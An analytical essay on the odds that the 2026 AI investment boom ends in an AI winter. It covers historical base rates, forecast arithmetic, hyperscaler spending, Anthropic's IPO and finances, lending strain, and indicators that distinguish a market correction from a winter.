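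### What past winters can tell a forecaster

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past. AI has had between one and three winters in the seventy years since 1956, depending on whether the troubles of the 1960s and 1970s count. One winter in seventy years implies about a 1.4% chance of a winter each year, or 7% over five years. Two winters imply 13% over five years, and three imply 19%.

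These figures are less precise than they look because they rest on only one or two winters in seventy years. If the true risk were 8% a year, we would expect between five and six winters over that period, but there would still be about a 2.5% chance of seeing no more than one. If the true risk were only 0.04% a year, there would be about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. With one winter on record, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a winter in the next five years therefore runs from about 0.2% to 33%. With two, it runs from about 2% to 40%.

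Even that calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. Private investors had little money in AI in 1965, so they could hardly have caused a bust then. Counting only from 1981 gives one winter in 45 years, or about a 10% chance over five years. A forecaster could instead count booms. The one earlier boom, in the 1980s, ended in a winter, and a rate of one out of one would make a winter after the present boom certain. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary boom that ended in a winter and one that did not, reduces the chance to 67%, with no limit on when the winter would come.

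Forecasters can also easily confuse the chance that a winter begins in a given year with the chance that one is under way. The 2023 post dates the two traditional winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Given those dates, AI had spent about 18% of its history in winter, but a new winter had begun in only about 3% of years.

Past AI winters are good evidence against putting the chance of another within five years at 0%, and they give little support for putting it at 80%. But to choose between 5% and 30%, a forecaster also needs evidence about the present boom, such as whether AI companies earn enough to pay for what they build.

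### Combining the numbers

A forecaster who has a probability for a bust can combine it with two conditional forecasts. Suppose there is a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2032 if funding continues, a 25% chance if funding collapses, and a 20% chance of a collapse. The unconditional forecast is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53%

The collapse lowers the forecast by seven percentage points, which is its 20% probability multiplied by the 35-point difference it makes. The forecast would be about 58% if the probability of a collapse were 5%, and 46% if it were 40%. People who disagree strongly about the odds of a collapse may therefore disagree much less about the odds of reaching the milestone.

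The 25% figure deserves as much attention as the probability of a collapse, and it depends on who could continue advanced AI work afterward. *Finance and AI timelines* suggests that after a market crash, the most advanced work might survive only inside profitable technology companies or with government support. Google could pay for its own research, and Microsoft and Amazon might rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. The chance of reaching the milestone might then stay close to 60%, but it could fall well below 25% if the large companies also lost interest.

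### Why funding and progress are hard to separate

The 53% is correct as arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that a bust would lower the chance of the milestone by seven points. Epoch AI describes investors looking at the returns from one increase in scale before they fund the next, so disappointing technology makes a bust more likely. It also makes the milestone less likely whatever investors do.

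This table divides 1,000 imaginary futures by how well the technology develops and whether funding collapses. Each cell shows how many of the futures in that group reach the milestone.

| | Funding continues | Funding collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology does well | 420 of 500 (84%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Technology disappoints | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All futures | 480 of 800 (60%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

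The bottom row contains the same 60% and 25% as before, and the total is still 53%. But most of the collapses happen in futures where the technology disappoints. Suppose a government guaranteed funding in all 200 futures where it would have collapsed, and each then had the same chance of success as similar futures where funding continued. The milestone would happen in 72 of them instead of 50, and the overall chance would rise from 53% to about 55%. The bust therefore accounts for only two of the seven points between 60% and 53%, and disappointing technology accounts for the other five.

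A forecaster who ignores this link can count the same bad news twice. In the example, someone who looked only at the technology and assumed steady funding would put the milestone's chance at 55%, which already allows for disappointment. Subtracting seven points for a possible bust would give 48%, which is too low.

The 5% estimate in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* carries this risk because it is largely a forecast about technology. Its author expected a winter mainly if AI systems stopped becoming more useful. The most likely reasons were that larger models would stop bringing improvements, that models couldn't handle situations unlike their training data, or that developers would run out of good data. Each of these would delay AI even if investors kept funding it.

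Other busts are much weaker evidence about the technology. Investors could lose money because competition drives down the price of AI systems that work very well, which was one of Remmelt's main worries. A recession could also cut funding regardless of progress. In the example, a collapse that was equally likely whether or not the technology did well would leave a 43% chance of reaching the milestone, compared with 25% after a collapse of unknown cause.

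## Could the AI investment boom of 2026 end in a winter?

The boom could end in a winter, but the trouble by early December 2026 was milder than that. Share prices had fallen, and lenders had become wary of companies that borrow to build data centres. However, the largest technology companies were still increasing their spending, and AI developers' revenue was still growing fast. A winter would require both spending and revenue to fall and stay low for years.

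### Spending, revenue and losses

Capital spending is the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware puts the 2025 total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion. Early in 2026 the four biggest American technology companies forecast about $650 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026). By October their plans had grown to as much as $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* lists about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

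Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, $740 billion in a single year is more than 2% of American GDP. The Apollo programme took less than 1% at its peak.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026. The total includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it doesn't measure annual AI spending. These commitments limit how far the companies can cut back, because they have to keep paying for the leases they have signed.

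The same article reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on long-lived assets. Alphabet can still report a large profit because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its expected life. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years pays $60 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year.

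The finances of AI developers are harder to see, since most are private. Anthropic is now an exception because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). It rose to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone.

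Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of an accounting rule. The research firm Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares its lenders could claim, and it had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash. The operating loss, which excludes these changes in value, was $1.26 billion.

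Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls this the largest share listing in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion listing in June. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began (AP, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*). By the close, the price had slipped to about $97 and the company was worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day on worries about AI. Investors were still buying, but they were becoming more selective.

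### How the boom could unwind

Debt is the most immediate weakness, especially for "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. Suppose a neocloud owes $10 billion and earns $1 billion a year after running costs. At 8% interest, it pays $800 million a year and survives. If it has to refinance at 16%, it owes $1.6 billion a year in interest and fails, even with the same chips and customers. In October, the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, passed 16%, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026).

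Higher interest rates hurt "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies, much less. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that the extra interest investors demand on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds had risen by about half a percentage point during the year. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in fiscal 2026. Half a percentage point on $420 billion is $2.1 billion a year, which is small compared with their capital spending.

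Suppliers also finance their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion without any money from an outside customer. Chipmakers also often finance customers less visibly, by guaranteeing the loans that pay for an AI company's chips and the rent on its data centres. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, one of its customers. It has also agreed that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell.

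Nvidia could afford a few such promises today. Its net income in its latest quarter was $65.3 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua, so two quarters of profit would more than cover the Ohio guarantee. But Nvidia would probably have to pay only if demand for AI computing collapsed, and its own sales would then be falling too. Such a guarantee protects a lender much better against one customer's failure than against a slump in the whole industry.

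AI chips also lose value quickly. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. To compete with new chips, the owner of an old one has to cut its rent by about 29% a year. After three years, the chip rents for 36% of its original rate and has already earned 73% of its six-year total. An owner who planned to repay a loan evenly over six years could run short in the second half. A shortage of new chips would keep rents higher, but a shortage is least likely in a bust.

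The boom also depends on a few buyers. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future purchases of cloud computing, and Kahn puts the total at up to $750 billion with chip leases included. At least $389.9 billion of that is committed to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Anthropic must pay much of the money even if its customers use its products very little, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business.

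If the $475 billion came due evenly over seven years, Anthropic would have to pay $68 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67 billion. If its growth stopped now, the payments would take all of its revenue and leave nothing for salaries. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, enough for almost two years of such payments.

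### The warnings of autumn 2026

*Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, Axios, October 2026) reported that companies had issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data-centre campus had fallen to prices that suggest lenders doubt they will be fully repaid.

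The pressure spread in early November. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value in one day. Reuters' sources said some banks had become reluctant in the previous few days to finance AI projects, even with guarantees from companies such as Google and Anthropic.

Banks had reasons for caution that had little to do with whether AI works. They limit how much they lend to any one industry, and many had reached that limit. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) adds that war in Iran and high oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress, lenders also worried about stricter oversight of data centres. AI companies could still borrow, however. Nebius, another neocloud, gave up a planned bond sale in October but borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup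 the same month, with assets as security. In November, Morgan Stanley still expected AI-related borrowing for 2026 to reach nearly $570 billion, more than double the 2025 total.

In Bank of America's monthly survey of professional investors, a record 38% said in November that companies were overinvesting, according to two reports on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *美银基金经理调查* (2026) and *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026). The survey ran from November 6 to 12 and covered 169 participants who managed $461 billion.

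| | Earlier surveys | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are overinvesting | Net 20% in November 2025, about 35% in early 2026 | 38% |
| An AI bubble is the biggest risk | 23% in October 2026 | 34% |
| Net share holding more technology stocks than usual | 37% in October 2026 | 12% |

A net figure subtracts the investors who hold the opposite view. The 2025 figure comes from Fortune (2025), and the AI bubble figures come from Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16% of the investors wanted companies to increase capital spending, and that 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. In the same survey, 38% thought hyperscalers' bonds were the most likely source of a credit crisis, which is separate from the 38% figure for overinvestment.

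A cut at one hyperscaler would not amount to a winter. If Meta reduced its $145 billion budget by a fifth, the four companies' combined budget would fall by only 4%. Only 3% of the investors predicted a recession, and they still held more technology shares than usual.

The survey has a mixed record as a guide to spending. When investors first complained of overinvestment in November 2025, companies were about to increase their budgets by 80%. Bank of America's own strategists did better in February 2026, when they predicted an "AI air pocket" later that year, according to Fortune (2026). Investors may be good at predicting share prices, but companies such as Amazon decide how many data centres to build.

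Private investment is also slowing. Minevich cites figures for global AI funding of $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. A careless definition would count this 57% fall in six months as a winter. But a few enormous deals can dominate a quarter, and some of the largest companies are now raising money on the stock market instead. Anthropic's listing raised almost 80% as much as the third-quarter total.

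### Can revenue catch up?

The sceptics' best argument is that the infrastructure will probably earn less than it costs. The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue. It calculates that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion over that period to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. The expected revenue is at most about 42% of that amount.

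The gap is too large to dismiss, though the comparison has two weaknesses. It is somewhat unfair to the builders, because a data centre that opens in 2030 will have earned little by the end of that year. Revenue forecasts are also unreliable in a market where one company can earn more than three times as much in a quarter as in the whole previous year. Chips from 2026 will be almost worthless in a decade, but Mills quotes Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of Reflection AI, who thinks businesses may need "a decade or two decades" to redesign their operations around AI.

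Growth may also slow before it closes the gap. Anthropic's revenue rose about 45% between the second and third quarters, which is very fast, but Mowshowitz considers that disappointing by the company's own standards. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors to expect slower growth. Companies that use AI heavily are also learning to save money with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

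The defenders can point to capability as well as revenue. METR's measured time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so the systems companies sell next year should do more than today's. During the 1980s boom, by contrast, expert systems became harder to maintain as they grew. Better systems make a general loss of interest less likely, though they don't guarantee profits.

Governments also have reasons to keep AI companies in business. Reuters reported in November 2026 that President Trump accepted the idea of guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. A government with that priority might rescue an important developer or give it defence contracts. But it would struggle to replace private capital spending worth more than 2% of GDP a year, and it would have little reason to repay a neocloud's lenders.

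Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, gives a different reason for calm. Critics have announced the end of the boom many times since 2022, including after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and share prices kept reaching new highs. Greenhaus told CNBC he would not read more into CoreWeave's troubles than into those earlier scares, though he doubted that every AI company could keep borrowing as interest rates rose.

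The value of a warning depends on how often it turns out to be false. Suppose a bust has a 10% chance of starting in any given year, and warnings like those of autumn 2026 come before 90% of busts. Such warnings raise the chance to only about 17% if they also appear in half of the years without a bust, and to 33% if they appear in a fifth of those years. Earlier AI scares were mostly about share prices, whereas this one involves lenders refusing loans. That is probably rarer, so it deserves more weight than Greenhaus gives it.

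Many of the people in this debate have money at stake. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that CoreWeave was improving and needed no rescue, but Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but OpenAI plans to sell its own shares in 2027. Goldman Sachs, whose forecasts of AI borrowing appear throughout the press, is one of the banks listed on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and earns fees for selling the shares. Their claims may still be true, but the audited parts of a company's accounts are better evidence than its executives' optimism.

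### How 2026 differs from the 1980s

| | 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of funds | Venture capitalists, large companies and government programmes | Mainly technology companies' profits, with growing amounts of debt |
| Working products | XCON saved one company $25–40 million a year, but few others had such clear results | Anthropic alone earned about $33 billion in nine months |
| Scale | About $1 billion of American commercial investment in 1985 | Up to $740 billion of capital spending by four companies |
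| Concentration | Many start-ups and customers, but one main technique | A few buyers, one leading chipmaker and one main technique |

The strongest reason to doubt a repeat is the difference in products. In 1984, speakers at an AI conference struggled to name successful expert systems. In 2026, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 on Anthropic's products over 12 months, according to Sacra. Anthropic does depend on a few big accounts, since its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, but no single customer provided more than 10%.

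Funding is also safer in one respect, because Alphabet and Microsoft can pay for AI with income from their other businesses, which the makers of Lisp machines could not do. But AI spending now exceeds what some of those businesses earn, and borrowing to cover the difference gives lenders a power over AI that they did not have in the 1980s.

The present boom is more dangerous than the one in the 1980s because it is larger. American commercial investment in AI in 1985 was roughly 0.02% of GDP, so its collapse hardly affected the economy. When spending a hundred times larger relative to GDP falls, it can bring down share prices and employment. The resulting recession would reduce customers' budgets for AI.

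Because AI spending is concentrated in four companies, they can keep the boom going against the wishes of most investors, as they did in 2026. But if two of them cut back, smaller companies could not make up the difference. Dependence on a single technique is also a risk, as it was in the 1980s, when investors all relied on hand-written rules. Almost all of today's spending assumes that large neural networks will keep improving with more compute.

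Another, less obvious parallel is with Lisp machines, which failed because ordinary workstations became good enough and cost less. Cheap open-weight models could likewise put the best-known developers of expensive models out of business, while AI itself carried on.

### What a bust would stop

Projects that still need financing would be the first to suffer. Builders could cancel data centres that exist only as plans, and lenders would have to decide whether to finish the half-built ones. Neoclouds would be in the most danger. Gartner already expects more than 80% of them to lose their independence by 2030. Start-ups that need another funding round would also suffer, for the reasons that theories of staged finance describe.

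The most advanced laboratories have more protection. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its revenue could have been about 40% lower and still covered that spending, though not its other costs. Alphabet's profits can fund Google's AI research. OpenAI's position is harder to judge. If the stock market closed to new companies before its planned listing, OpenAI would need money from private investors or its suppliers instead.

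A bust would also leave cheap equipment behind. The usual comparison is with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Many went bankrupt after 2000, and new owners who bought their cable cheaply could carry data for less.

Chips left over from a boom are much less useful than leftover cable. Fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can make an old cable carry more data by replacing the equipment at each end. An unused chip does not improve, and if a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, new chips will offer 2.7 times as much for the same price after three years. Old chips also take electricity to run, so they may not be worth using even if they were free. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer, and since they take years to build, having them already in place could help a later boom start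 faster.

Cheap chips could still help research for a year or two. If a laboratory's budget and the price of renting chips both halve, the laboratory can rent as many chips as before. University groups might get access to hardware they could not afford during the boom. But a developer that was confident of growth and signed long contracts at the old prices would gain little. Anthropic's commitments are largely of this kind.

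### Telling a correction from a winter

A market correction is a fall in share prices, often of about 10% from a recent peak. It can happen within days and needn't affect research. A 50% fall in investment would be much more serious, but the four largest companies would still be spending $370 billion a year, about 10% less than in 2025. How long the fall lasts matters more than its size. The indicators below move at different speeds, and they are more informative together than any one is alone.

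| Indicator | Correction | Winter | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | Grows slowly or dips for a year | Falls by half and stays low for several years | Still rising |
| AI developers' revenue | Grows more slowly | Falls for several quarters | Anthropic's up 45% in a quarter |
| Rental of AI chips | Prices fall and customers use more | Prices and use fall together | Suppliers report strong demand |
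| Lending | Weak borrowers pay much more | Strong borrowers can't or won't borrow for AI | Some banks also hesitate over guaranteed loans |
| Research budgets | Laboratories cut side projects | Laboratories cut their main experiments | Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research compute and infrastructure in six months |

Only lending shows clear signs of strain, and mainly for riskier companies. The strain could spread, because trouble at a neocloud can reach a chipmaker that has guaranteed its obligations, but so far the largest buyers have not pulled back as lenders have.

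Chip rental data can distinguish between two causes of falling prices. If prices drop while customers use more chips, supply has grown faster than demand, which hurts chip owners but helps AI progress. If customers are also using fewer chips, they have probably found that AI isn't worth what they paid.

People could easily mistake slower growth in capital spending for the start of a winter. In July 2026 the bank UBS forecast that hyperscalers' spending would grow 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read, in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Annual spending would then rise from $740 billion in 2026 to about $980 billion in 2028. Chipmakers' share prices could fall a long way because investors had expected more, even while companies installed more new computing power than in any previous year.

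A forecaster should therefore pay less attention to share prices than to the budgets the hyperscalers announce for 2027 and whether they stick to them. A lower budget at one company could reflect its own problems, but cuts at three or four, together with falling revenue at the AI developers, would be the best early evidence of a winter. Showing that the fall in spending was lasting would take at least another year.
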